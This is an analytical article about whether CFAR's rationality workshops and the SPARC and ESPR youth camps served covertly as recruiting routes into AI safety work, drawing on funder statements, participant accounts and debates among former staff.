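Salamon promised full information, even where it led to the "wrong" conclusion, and methods that students could safely understand. In the follow-up post of 12 December 2016, she added a broader standard, that CFAR should run workshops that good people with various starting views would, on reflection, still want to attend. Meeting that standard requires CFAR to disclose its aims, because people cannot approve on reflection of an aim they have never heard about.

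She also listed things that CFAR would not do, which makes the promises more credible. It was too small to cover everything, so it would not give equal emphasis to every use of rationality or try to reach all kinds of people equally. Instead, it would look for people who could train their reasoning skills with CFAR and do more for AI safety as a result. A commenter approved of this candour, and thought it would be wrong for staff to pretend to have no views or for an organisation to hide its views. The same commenter wanted even the shortest statement of CFAR's mission to include the promise about information, because the practice is unusual and outsiders would need a strong signal to believe in it.

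The promises covered what teachers would tell students about the world, but a teacher could keep them without ever saying, "I hope you will apply to MIRI." They were also hard to enforce, since a student rarely knows what a teacher has left out.

### Two kinds of program, 2017 to 2020

After the announcement, CFAR made little effort to hide its interest in AI. In January 2017 it published case studies of its effect on existential risk, with MIRI and the Future of Life Institute among the examples. It held a workshop for MIRI's researchers that November, and from 2018 it helped run the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, whose recruiting purpose was public. CFAR also continued its mainline workshop, which had no AI classes.

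People could therefore choose between a program with AI in the title and one without. That is a reasonable arrangement if the staff of the general workshop don't recruit there, but they did not entirely refrain. A former employee who was leaving around 2018 later wrote that from 2015 to 2018 CFAR had mostly not been a funnel into MIRI in its effort, programs or curriculum. But the same person recalled that at its regular programs CFAR "kept its eyes out" for promising people who might want to get more involved with MIRI. For these years the charge comes down to this habit, which is milder than a secret recruiting program and common among teachers. Participants who had read only the description of the classes would not have expected it, though those who had read CFAR's mission statement might have.

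Salamon has also said that at the time she believed she had to present CFAR as run in the best or most rational way. When somebody publicly proposed a better way, she felt obliged to adopt it, refute it, or keep such people from objecting next time, for example by "withholding information about our workings". She was withholding this information more from potential critics than from paying guests, but the critics' opinions would have been useful to the guests.

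### Sabien and Salamon in 2025

The dispute started again when Salamon announced the new workshops in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook and was its curriculum director for a long time, commented that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He had had no contact with CFAR since leaving in 2019, and said he could not confidently predict what the new workshops would be like. But he did not trust some of the people running them. He wrote that he had told one of them so in an email in June 2022 and had received no answer.

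Another commenter asked Sabien whether he thought the earlier workshops had been careful and only expected the new ones to be worse. He answered that the earlier ones had not been careful enough either. In the same reply, he accused certain staff of having unstated agendas that could come before a participant's interests, and said he had observed this directly.

He estimated that this caused no trouble for at least 95 percent of participants, but he did not mean this as reassurance. He asked readers to compare professionals who always have a client's interests at heart with professionals who do so except in the rare cases where they "can make some interesting use of you". Total attendance was about 1,900, so the remaining five percent would be at most 95 visits. If he is right, those visits would be concentrated among the people whom staff found most useful, so a survey showing that most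 guests were satisfied would hardly detect the problem.

Salamon replied that she disagreed if Sabien was describing her or any other member of the team. She said she had felt a duty of care to participants then and still did. When she had an agenda that affected her dealings with a participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she "generally shared it with them". She said the mistakes she had been trying to correct since 2020 were about how CFAR shaped its community and encouraged people to share a single story about what they were doing. She did not accept that staff had failed in basic honesty toward individuals.

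Salamon's reply does answer the charge, but it has limits. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and Salamon was the one who judged when an agenda was relevant. A conversation at the workshop also comes too late to affect a guest's decision to pay and attend. She can speak about her own intentions, but Sabien was accusing several people.

A commenter called CronoDAS raised a different problem, writing that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't, but that others trust them more. The comment cited no research, but its logic applies to workshops. A participant who hears an instructor say "I should mention that I recruit for MIRI" may become less wary of the advice that follows, when they should discount it. Salamon conceded the point and said she had not meant to suggest that disclosure made anyone neutral. Her reply therefore answers the charge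 that she hid her agenda better than the charge that she put it ahead of participants' interests.

The two then disagreed about what Sabien had originally written, because he had edited his comment. Salamon remembered an earlier version that specifically accused her of not disclosing conflicts of interest, and said she had been answering that accusation. Sabien listed his edits, which included adding the words about agendas not being explicit, and maintained that his central claim had not changed. He also pointed out that he was talking about more than AI. Salamon answered that she did not think there had ever been problems of the kind he described.

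Sabien gave no examples. He said he was being as specific as he could under constraints he did not want, and that he did not wish to damage the community needlessly. One reader objected that a warning without details leaves an organisation under suspicion indefinitely, because nobody can answer an unstated complaint. The objection is sound, and so is the reply that a former employee may have confidences to keep. Sabien's three years inside the organisation make his testimony worth more than an outsider's suspicion, but readers cannot tell whether he saw something serious or something they would have considered minor.

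Other evidence from the thread does not settle the question. A former colleague backed Salamon, but wrote mainly about the workshops for computer scientists, which were openly advertised and so hardly raise the issue of concealment. Sabien's first comment stood at minus two after eighteen people had voted, which he took as a sign that nearly half agreed with him. He argued that a split vote is what one would expect if CFAR had harmed a few people and treated the rest well. That is true, but the vote could also have split because readers were voting on whether they liked him or CFAR.

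Later that year, in a fundraising appeal titled *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon acknowledged Sabien's opposition and said that some old friends and colleagues also had doubts. She published a list of the principles that CFAR meant to follow and promised to review them every three months and announce any change of mind. If CFAR could not support itself under the new approach, she planned to close it rather than return to the old one. She wrote that her own reasons for running CFAR "do and don't relate to AI safety; it's complicated", and promised a separate post. That is not yet a simple answer, but it is more than a participant in 2013 could have learned from CFAR.

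### What outside critics have documented

The best-documented outside criticism concerns CFAR's early publicity. A LessWrong commenter collected passages from the old website and argued that any reader would conclude from them that CFAR wanted to raise the "sanity waterline", the general level of good reasoning in society. The commenter wrote that if this was not the goal, the statements were deceptive in a way "very unlikely to have been accidental". Another reader found a donor who had given CFAR $100 for the second time in 2015 with the words "Let's raise that sanity waterline!"

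Salamon answered that the founders had at first imagined reaching hundreds of thousands of people or more through clubs and schools, but by the time of the 2012 minicamps had mostly settled on teaching small groups who were willing to pay and practise. She accepted much of the criticism, however. CFAR's public statements had been "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way", she wrote, because the staff had conflicting visions and avoided disappointing anyone who hoped for one of them. When they wrote fundraising appeals, they asked what would "sound good and be true" without first deciding which community they were committed to serving. A colleague who had also written on CFAR's behalf said that this did not describe their own efforts, and doubted that it described most of Salamon's.

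The quotations show that CFAR advertised something broader than it was doing, but not that anyone intended this as a way to bring people into AI safety. Salamon's explanation, that a divided staff chose words that would please everybody, accounts for the quotations equally well. Most of the difference was in scale, and a donor who expected CFAR to improve the thinking of millions would have been disappointed even if CFAR had had no interest in AI.

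Salamon has nevertheless made two admissions that go further than anything her critics have documented. She now sees "some problems" in having helped MIRI and taken money from donors worried about AI while teaching hobbyists who were not necessarily looking for that. She has also written that she and some colleagues drew people into ways of finding meaning that made them "easier to influence and control", although she would not have put it that way at the time. The second admission is hard to reconcile with her statement that staff met their basic duties to every participant, unless one accepts her distinction between shaping a community and mistreating a person in it. That distinction may not reassure a participant who moved to the Bay Area because of that community.

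Other accusations have much less evidence behind them. In the same discussion, a commenter recalled an old Twitter thread by someone troubled by a camp for mathematics olympiad students. As the commenter remembered it, this person believed that CFAR was offering to teach the teenagers general reasoning skills while really trying to manipulate them into AI safety research. The commenter had looked for the thread but could not find it.

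## Camps for mathematically gifted teenagers

The Twitter thread about the olympiad camp may be lost, but anyone can check its accusation against published documents. SPARC and ESPR tell applicants on their websites what they teach. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was their main funder for years and published reasons for its grants. It hoped the grants would achieve something narrower than the camps' descriptions of themselves suggest, and critics could take this as proof that the camps exist to recruit.

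### What applicants read

SPARC, a free ten-day camp for high-school students, has looked for mathematical talent from the start. Andrew Critch described it in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* as a camp for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. Three students at a recent camp had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

SPARC's *Student life* page shows applicants four sample classes. "Noticing" is a mindfulness practice. A class on cognitive biases covers ways to counteract them, with a warning that nobody fully succeeds. "Superforecasting" uses Bayes' rule to help students calibrate their confidence, and "Statistical street fighting" teaches them to catch false claims with basic arithmetic. None of the four concerns AI or effective altruism. Students take three seminars each morning in groups of six to eight, choose electives after lunch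 and hear a speaker in the evening.

SPARC's 2026 appeal to donors on Manifund gives a different list, with "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" among its rationality topics, along with estimation, causal inference and agency. SPARC's AI safety teachers have worked at MATS and BlueDot, two organisations that train people for the field, and its guest speakers have come from the AI company Anthropic as well as from finance and software firms. A student deciding whether to apply will probably read the page with the sample classes and not the appeal. SPARC is hardly concealing the difference, though, since both pages are public and it presents the sample classes only as examples.

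ESPR, too, is free and lasts ten days. It usually brings about 30 mathematically talented students and a dozen staff to a country house in Somerset, England. Its *FAQ* lists six subjects: information theory, cryptography, communication skills, game theory, judgment under uncertainty and AI. Its home page mentions "AI evaluation", which usually means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. Neither the *FAQ* nor the home page mentions effective altruism.

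ESPR also publishes the schedule of an example day, which includes no classes about AI. One class, "Defense against the dark arts", teaches students to notice when a skilled speaker is getting them to do things that reasons could not persuade them to do. It uses everyday examples, such as a car salesperson who claims that a deal ends today. A camp that wanted to manipulate its students would be unwise to offer this class, although a teenager may suspect a car salesperson more readily than an admired instructor.

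AI safety used to be more prominent in ESPR's description. ESPR (2021) listed it as one of six topics and named the existential-risk researcher Shahar Avin among past speakers. *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), an article for the Future of Life Institute, went further and called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk". The phrase may be loose, since the article is about SPARC and mentions ESPR only in passing, but it may also fairly describe the earliest camps, which CFAR ran.

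The Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) has been a separate camp for students mainly interested in AI since 2023. It is run by FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that now runs ESPR. Students aged 16 to 21 study how current AI systems work and how they relate to mathematical theories of the human mind. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, the two camps share an application form and some content. In *Ages 16-21 Apply to PAIR and ESPR*, the organisers describe PAIR as being about AI and ESPR as being about "Everything, including AI and Reasoning". Because FABRIC openly runs an AI camp, it has less reason to hide another one inside ESPR.

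### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy explains its thinking most fully in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, about the first grant, in 2016. Good Ventures, which supplies much of the money Open Philanthropy directs, publishes shorter notices of the same grants, such as *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*. Open Philanthropy ended its support for SPARC in 2024 with what it called, in *SPARC — General Support*, an "exit grant", usually a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other donors. It gave no reason for stopping.

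| Camp | Date | Amount | Stated reason | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | May 2016 | $304,000 | More interest in effective altruism, "and therefore in causes we are likely to support" | Open Philanthropy |
| SPARC | 2018 | $560,000 | "greater awareness of effective altruism" and of issues important to its community | Open Philanthropy |
| SPARC | August 2022 | $700,000 | Students might take up ideas related to "effective altruism and longtermism" | Good Ventures |
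| SPARC | August 2024 | $180,000 | Operational support, as an "exit grant" | Open Philanthropy |
| ESPR | May 2017 | $340,000 | To "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact" | Open Philanthropy |
| ESPR | About 2019 | $510,000 | Growing the community of people focused on "global catastrophic risk reduction" | Open Philanthropy |
| ESPR | Probably about 2022 | $4,715,000 | The same, with an alumni residency in London | Open Philanthropy |

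The last two dates are estimates. Open Philanthropy made the $510,000 grant soon after ESPR separated from CFAR in 2019. The largest grant probably dates from about 2022, because PAIR's organisers write that "increased resources" have let them run several camps a year since then. The seven grants total about $7.3 million, and the largest accounts for nearly two thirds of that.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now, and people who hold it often worry about human extinction. Good Ventures cites longtermism as part of the reason for the 2022 grant to SPARC and files the grant under "global catastrophic risks capacity building". Open Philanthropy placed the largest ESPR grant under building the community concerned with catastrophic risk, while Good Ventures placed it under "growing and empowering the EA community".

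These headings are poor evidence of what anyone wanted from the camps. Open Philanthropy now files even the 2016 grant under catastrophic risks, though at the time it presented the grant as support for the effective altruism community. Its written explanations are better evidence. In 2016 it wrote that it was "especially interested" in the possibility that SPARC would make students more aware of effective altruism and of the issues that community cared about, including risks from advanced AI.

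Open Philanthropy also wanted to free up time for SPARC's organisers. Several of them, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were researchers whose other work it valued, and they were spending time on travel bookings and fundraising. Much of the grant was meant to relieve them of these tasks, partly by paying half the salary of a logistics manager. SPARC received $137,000 for 2016, compared with the roughly $90,000 it had spent in 2015.

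Open Philanthropy's five follow-up questions about SPARC concerned the logistics manager and corporate fundraising. In the same year it gave CFAR $120,000 for a European pilot camp of about 20 students, which became ESPR. It planned to ask whether the pilot had attracted good students, whether they had enjoyed it and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had gone well. For CFAR's adult programs, it wanted to know whether groups working on AI risk had hired anyone or found new donors as a result. It apparently did not expect the camps to produce recruits in the same way, though the students were still at school and it would have had to wait years to count any.

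### From a funder's motive to a camp's purpose

The critics would argue that the camps exist to produce interest in effective altruism and AI, because Open Philanthropy paid for that interest and the camps took the money knowing this. The camps did know, since SPARC's staff reviewed the 2016 page before Open Philanthropy published it, and ESPR's staff did the same for the $510,000 grant.

A funder's aims don't establish what the instructors were trying to do, because a funder can pay for a by-product. A bank may sponsor a youth orchestra to meet wealthy parents, while the conductor is only trying to teach music. SPARC's instructors also had little financial reason to adopt the funder's aims. In 2016, Anna Salamon was the only main organiser paid for her work on the camp, and her salary was mostly for running CFAR.

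The camps' present funding makes it look even weaker to infer a camp's purpose from its funder's motive. SPARC costs between $100,000 and $150,000 a year. It told donors in 2026 that it had $120,000 from "quant sponsors" (quantitative trading firms) and did not want to depend on them alone. ESPR names as its funder Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic group that wants to build "a better math talent system in the U.S." That aim is a poor guide to ESPR's own purpose, since ESPR brings its students to Somerset, England.

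If a camp's staff and classes revealed its purpose, SPARC would exist to supply trading firms with mathematicians. A former trader teaches its class on markets, and an employee of a trading firm is on the staff. Few people would call that a bait-and-switch, perhaps because most people know that trading firms want to hire mathematicians, whereas few parents have heard of AI safety organisations.

Both camps still teach about AI after changing funders. SPARC has AI safety classes two years after the exit grant, and ESPR teaches AI evaluation. The instructors therefore probably teach the subject because they think it matters rather than because a donor wanted it, and would have taught it under any funder who let them. Critics have stronger evidence if they look at the organisers' own aims instead of donor influence.

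### What the organisers said they wanted

*Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), the most awkward document for SPARC, predates all of the grants. In it, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, listed SPARC among its projects. The post was part of a series on how to "purchase" reductions in AI risk. The institute wanted young mathematicians because they were "more open to considering radical ideas like AI risk", not yet committed to careers and status, and better at inventing new mathematics. It put SPARC's cost at roughly $30,000 and said the camp would have no classes on existential risk but would "attract young talent toward efficient altruism in general".

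A reader asked why SPARC should work better than established summer programs such as Ross and PROMYS, which already taught mathematics very well. The reply was that those programs did not teach what SPARC taught, "and they don't put these young students into contact with us". Here, an organisation that was helping to start the camp hoped to find recruits through it. The absence of AI classes does not count against this, because the plan was to make contact with the students, whatever the classes covered.

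SPARC's organisers made a similar case in a 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, which recommended $88,050 for it. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the proposal. The organisers argued that the next generation of AI researchers ought to be thoughtful and "safety-conscious", and proposed a camp that would emphasise AI, correcting biases and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with "AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's effects on society.

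People who apply for grants stress whatever the donor cares about, and this donor was paying for AI safety research. The organisers may therefore have exaggerated how much an ordinary SPARC had to do with AI safety. If they meant what they wrote, applicants were entitled to know that AI safety careers would be a primary consideration.

In *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, an appeal from around the same time, Critch wrote that SPARC was "actually working". As evidence, he said that alumni had formed or joined groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity. This suggests that he wanted the camp to do more than teach clear thinking, since he didn't cite evidence that the students' reasoning had improved. He did think clear thinking was connected to concern for these causes, because scope insensitivity keeps even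 talented people from grasping very large problems unless they reason about them deliberately.

Other instructors describe the purpose differently. Yan Zhang, SPARC's director, told Davey that the camp discusses effective altruism a great deal, "but we don't push the students to become EA". According to the interview, the camp's official aim is to prepare future leaders in any field, including medicine and law. Zhang thought most of these students needed social skills more than further mathematics, and he taught classes on social skills himself. In *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, ESPR's organisers say they want to run camps they "would have enjoyed and benefited from as teenagers".

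The timetable is closer to Zhang's description than to the 2015 proposal. SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017. Two two-week camps would have had room for about sixty classes at three seminars a day, the rate on its current schedule. Several of the classes on these topics were purely technical, such as one on optimisation and one on the programming library TensorFlow. Christiano taught two that sound closer to what critics have in mind, "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding".

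SPARC's critics are partly right about its history. Some of the people who started and ran the camp hoped it would lead students toward AI safety, and they told donors so more plainly than they seem to have told applicants. The evidence does not support the stronger accusation that the general curriculum was a pretext, since most of the teaching was about other subjects. The case against ESPR is weaker, because it rests on Open Philanthropy's hopes and one phrase in an article about another camp, and because ESPR has listed AI among its subjects for years.

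### Influence outside the classroom

Counting classes may miss most of a camp's effect. ESPR reports that alumni "consistently" say the classes are not the point and often mention the atmosphere and the other participants instead. SPARC's founders came to believe that conversations after class often had more effect than the classes, so they set aside time for one-to-one talks. A student who attended no session on AI could still spend several evenings talking with an instructor who works on it.

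*Things SPARC*, by Evan Chen, is the most detailed account by a former student. Chen attended in 2013 and 2014, returned as a counsellor in 2015, and credited the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used. His list includes using probabilities in a meaningful way, recognising game theory in ordinary life, guarding his time and dropping activities that added little, but nothing about AI. He also lists a greater willingness to take unusual paths, and gives the example of more or less dropping out of high school to train for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

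Chen also thought that people underestimated the peer group, which made it normal to think about rationality, much as mathematics contests do for hard problems. In 2018 he added a warning that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015 and that his own values had changed too. He did not say what the new direction was. The first Open Philanthropy grant and the AI classes of 2016 and 2017 came in those years, but *SPARC applications are now live*, by a former student, suggests that the camp had broadened from its original interest in AI alignment and effective altruism. The student was as enthusiastic as Chen, and told readers that finding their "tribe" was "not something to be overlooked".

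Both accounts are evidence that students enjoyed and valued the camp. They are weaker evidence that nobody felt pressured, because people who disliked a camp at 17 seldom write about it afterwards, and people who were persuaded by one don't usually feel they were pushed. A teenager who has just found a group of like-minded friends for the first time has a strong reason to adopt their concerns. The Singularity Institute counted openness to radical ideas as an advantage of recruiting the young, and critics can cite the same openness as a reason for more care. But young people may be more open only because they have less to lose by changing their minds, which would make them better judges of a strange argument than a professor with a career to protect.

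Younger students also depend more on what adults tell them beforehand, and many need a parent's agreement. ESPR's notes for parents cover airport pickups, first aid and crisis training. On its staff page, ESPR describes one instructor as a researcher on "value learning", a branch of AI alignment, and another as helping to run a research program on making AI beneficial. A parent would have to know the field already to see why this might matter.

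## The alternatives: training with no cause attached, or open recruitment

Parents could judge ESPR more easily if the camp had nothing to do with AI safety, or if it called itself an AI safety camp. Supporters of cause neutrality have proposed the first remedy for the adult programs, and supporters of open recruitment have proposed the second. Both groups dislike a general course whose teachers privately hope that students will take up AI safety.

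### How a cause could spoil the methods

The lawyer from the 2011 minicamp, who worked on homelessness, made the fullest argument for neutrality in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. The lawyer wrote that neutrality mattered mainly because it protected the methods of rationality, which were still young. If an organisation officially holds that AI risk is the most important cause, and its staff work and socialise almost entirely with people who agree, they will be tempted to look for and promote only the methods that support that view. Students would then learn the best methods for making people care about AI risk, which may not be the best methods for thinking.

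The blogger Ozy Brennan made the same point with a different cause, in response to the mission statement CFAR published that December. Brennan imagined a "Deworming CFAR" devoted to giving people cheap pills against parasitic worms. Researchers disagree about how much good the pills do in the long run, so a student who learns to read scientific studies may become less keen on them. In a passage that readers discussed in *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, Brennan suggested that the staff might avoid teaching people to read studies, or might teach it, notice that students lost enthusiasm for deworming, and conclude that reading studies makes people more irrational.

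Brennan's imaginary staff are honest, and in the second case they even run an experiment. Their mistake is to treat agreement with the cause as a sign of good reasoning, which is easy to do when the cause seems obviously right.

One reader accepted that CFAR ran this risk, but thought that an organisation that couldn't pass such an elementary test of rationality would fail with or without a cause. That view is too optimistic, because real cases are less clear than Brennan's. A class that makes students doubt AI risk may be teaching them to weigh evidence, or only to dismiss strange ideas. The staff would have to decide which after watching a few dozen people, and a preference for one answer does the most harm when there is so little evidence.

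Another reply was that neutrality can distort teaching too. If careful reasoning does show that AI risk is the most important problem, teachers who act as if it doesn't are misrepresenting what they know. This is true, but a neutral school could still discuss AI risk, as long as it didn't decide in advance what students should conclude.

Readers also disliked the comparison with deworming. Deworming appeals to donors because the remedy is known and cheap, whereas nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, so people who work on it need to reason better than they do now. That explains why an AI organisation would want to teach reasoning, but it does not make the staff any less likely to protect their cause.

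### A problem with no early sign of failure

The lawyer also argued that AI risk is a bad subject for testing methods of thinking, because nobody can check progress on it. With global warming, anyone can check the average temperature, and people who have spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a warhead know that they are doing badly. A school that wanted its methods to reduce AI risk would not know whether they were working. The lawyer doubted that anyone would tell the school if it was failing. If CFAR trained the best experts and they came to see it as a source of wisdom, few of them might still be able to criticize it.

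A defender answered that AI risk was important enough to work on without such feedback, and that people who felt its urgency would have more sympathy for CFAR's staff. The lawyer did sympathise, and would not have urged anyone who longed to work on AI to teach general classes instead. Urgency is a reason to work on AI, but thinking techniques are better developed on problems whose answers arrive within a year or two. The lawyer's argument is slightly weaker now than in 2016, because researchers can test how existing AI systems behave, but they still can't count the catastrophes they have prevented.

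### The people who stay away

An AI label also drives some people away. The participant who had enjoyed a workshop while doubting MIRI's research said in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that the reaction they most feared on mentioning rationalists was "oh, the basilisk people?" The basilisk is a notorious thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Another commenter expected outsiders to suspect a hidden agenda in any class that an AI safety organisation taught, even if there was none.

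The lawyer worried more about what CFAR would fail to learn from the people who stayed away. People who put AI risk first may think alike, and a school that meets only them will learn only what they can teach it, even if everyone there is honest. This is a better reason for neutrality than wanting more customers. A technique such as Double Crux has to work for people unlike its inventors, and its teachers can find out whether it does only by teaching it to such people.

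Salamon made a similar argument later, around the end of 2019, when she explained why CFAR still ran its mainline workshops instead of spending the time on AI. Without them, she wrote, CFAR would feel like a table with too few legs. It was spreading unusual mental techniques and needed thoughtful people from many backgrounds to report which ones helped them and which disrupted their lives. Otherwise it might end up with techniques that suited only AI alignment work. By her figures, programs for potential alignment researchers had taken about half of the staff's workshop days in the past year, while mainline workshops, reunions and similar events had taken about 30 percent over two years. She accepted part of the lawyer's case, but she valued the general workshops partly because they helped keep the AI work sound.

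### One organisation or two

Open Philanthropy had started inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later split off. A commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* suggested a similar split for CFAR, with a new organisation working to improve reasoning about AI while CFAR stayed general. The commenter thought that the general organisation should keep CFAR's name, because it would benefit more from the name, and that a split would be easier early than late. Salamon guessed that there was not enough money or staff for a good separate organisation, but the commenter guessed that there was, or would be within a few years.

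Another commenter proposed a thought experiment. Two copies of CFAR start with the same staff, one neutral and the other devoted to AI safety, and work for two years without sharing anything. Each then writes a curriculum for the other. If the neutral copy wrote a better AI safety curriculum than the AI safety copy had written for itself, the focus on AI safety would be harming AI safety work.

The lawyer predicted roughly that result. The lawyer would have welcomed CFAR running two seminars a quarter for AI researchers and two for the public. If CFAR ran all four for AI researchers, the lawyer expected it to lose more by no longer hearing from people with other interests than it gained from the two extra seminars, so that specialising completely would increase AI risk. Neither side had numbers to support its guess.

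Salamon answered that CFAR was too small to pursue every use of rationality. This surprised a reader who thought of rationality as the general principles of finding the truth, and who asked how far the teaching had to be tailored to a use. The question is fair, because the more general the skill is, the less it should matter who is being taught.

A commenter on *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement* speculated that CFAR had become good at helping people improve their lives but had struggled to teach epistemic rationality, the skill of forming beliefs that match the evidence. Most people make poor students of this skill, the commenter suggested, because they seldom need to apply probability theory to mediocre evidence, whereas people working on AI need to do so constantly. This is plausible, but doctors and intelligence analysts also need the skill, and they often find out whether they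 were right.

The lawyer agreed with defenders that the staff should not hide their views on AI, but said that if all of CFAR's leaders were "obsessed with AI risk", CFAR should recruit some who cared about other things. Recruiting them would take longer than rewriting a mission statement, but it would do more for the curriculum because it would change who decides which methods to keep.

In the most original reply, a commenter argued that a declared aim helps a group's members coordinate. They all know that the others are committed to AI safety, and that the others know it too, so one member can make plans that depend on another's without first checking that they want the same thing. Nobody could rely on this, the commenter argued, if CFAR presented itself as neutral. The commenter admitted that the benefit would be hard to measure, but distrusted anyone who was confident that it was small.

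This argument is good for a research team, which needs people to divide up a task, but much less persuasive for a school, where a student who rejects the shared aim may be the one who notices a bad argument. The lawyer doubted that the two sides could settle the matter, noting that a lawyer who worked on homelessness preferred a general focus, while mathematicians and engineers who worked on AI preferred a narrow one.

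### The case for saying so in the title

During the same debate, someone asked how CFAR could sell rationality training to people at the top of the AI field, who were already successful. One answer was that CFAR should instead offer them "a workshop for rationally thinking about AGI risks". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) They would know what they were coming for, and anyone uninterested could ignore the invitation.

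Effective altruists have had a similar argument about their own programs. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's online forum, discusses the claim that recruiting openly for AI careers is more honest, because organisers had always measured their success partly by how many people moved into AI work and were now being clearer about it. The essay replies that this assumes the point in dispute. If organisers really wanted people to do the most good, whatever that turned out to be, then it mattered that people worked it out for themselves.

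Open recruitment ("come and work on AI safety") deceives nobody, but it also doesn't help anyone decide whether AI safety is the right thing to work on. People who want that help have to find it elsewhere, which is an argument for keeping a neutral school as well.

Some of the movement's organisers have nevertheless moved toward openness. *Update on cause area focus working group* describes a group that discussed whether to promote effective altruism or its separate causes. On a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant promoting only the causes by name, most answers fell between 6 and 8. The group also agreed that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran three conferences a year, should replace one with a conference openly about AI risk or existential risk. Members mainly thought trying this would be informative, so they were not yet certain it would work better.

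### The workshops for computer scientists

The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops were the closest CFAR and MIRI came to open recruitment. In 2016 CFAR had tried a cruder version, a standard workshop for people in machine learning, with 23 participants and an extra day of discussion about AI alignment. The later series began in February 2018 and ran about nine times a year, with around 15 participants each time. If it kept up that pace until early 2020, it offered about 270 places, though some people came more than once.

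MIRI said the purpose was to provide a place for discussion and introduce "some thinking tools for people interested in reasoning about AI risk". The staff covered rationality material, forecasting, ideas about where the technical problems lie and possible directions for research. They looked for participants in communities whose thinking seemed suited to these problems, such as functional programmers, who build software largely out of mathematical functions. Participants stayed in a former bed-and-breakfast near the Pacific, and MIRI paid for their flights from anywhere in the world.

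A former colleague of Salamon's, writing in 2025, called the workshops "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI" and remembered seeing them described that way on the website. The colleague believed that all or most participants had passed a technical interview before MIRI invited them. However, MIRI's page about the workshops repeatedly mentions AI risk but doesn't mention jobs. MIRI may have changed the wording, or the colleague may have remembered what applicants learned in their interviews. Salamon has said that the workshops were only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that she hoped participants would go on to various careers in AI safety.

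In any case, an applicant could see that the subject was AI. Salamon reported that over two years the programs for alignment researchers had helped educate a sizable number of the people MIRI hired. She did not say how many MIRI would have found anyway.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* is the most detailed account by a participant. Milchior, who had a background in logic and automata theory, applied to MIRI after Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for it, wrote in February 2019 that software engineers in effective altruism should apply if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior took an online quiz and had two one-hour calls with a researcher, the second one technical. MIRI then gave him a two-day programming task and paid him more for two hours of it than a French doctoral student makes in a day. It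 also wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding.

He spent four days in classes of about 70 minutes, in groups small enough for discussion. Some participants could cite AI safety papers from memory, while others had come out of curiosity. Many classes taught general techniques such as Double Crux. There were also three sessions of circling, a group conversation in which people try to notice what they are feeling and put it into words. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. The usual complaint about CFAR is the opposite, that people come for personal development and get AI.

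Milchior found it awkward to talk openly about his feelings among people who might hire him. Instructors asked participants to practise the techniques on a personal problem. His biggest problem was that he needed a salary, and the instructor helping him might later have a say in whether he got one. Staff also asked him to fill in a feedback form on the workshop before he knew the result of his application. About half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further with him for now.

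The effect on discussion is more worrying than the awkwardness. Shlegeris gave a talk comparing the computing done by brains, and by all of evolution, with the computing power of machines, then asked the group what was wrong with the argument, as a teacher of reasoning should. Milchior thought the whole approach made no sense, because complicated programs don't work until somebody has made a precise effort to build them, but he gave a milder answer. He found his real objection hard to put into words, and he also thought it "probably would not have helped my recruitment either".

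Milchior shared some of his doubts, telling staff more than once that he thought the risk was lower than they did. One of them replied that his questions showed he did not really understand it. A commenter who had attended the 2016 workshop disagreed and thought Milchior had understood the arguments rather well. The teaching worked at least once. In a discussion just after the Double Crux class, he realised that he differed from most of the staff largely because he was far more pessimistic about the future of scientific research. He still left without knowing what he could do about AI safety, or why the staff considered the danger so high.

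Shlegeris replied that Milchior had misunderstood several people, but he agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. He said he tried to be open with applicants and believed he had warned Milchior about the double role. He also wrote that before the workshop his best guess had been that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, and that the workshop had confirmed this. Milchior answered that he would have liked to hear this beforehand, though he admitted he had never asked. He was glad he had gone, and had written the post mainly for future applicants.

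Other replies suggest that his experience was not typical. One commenter thought that most people at such events managed to ignore the effect on their job prospects, but that the problem was common across the community and had no obvious solution. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who worked with MIRI, had attended perhaps eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to explain AI safety to other computer scientists. MIRI had let him choose his own projects, and he joked that its leader could not have found "a more effective way to leash me to his cause".

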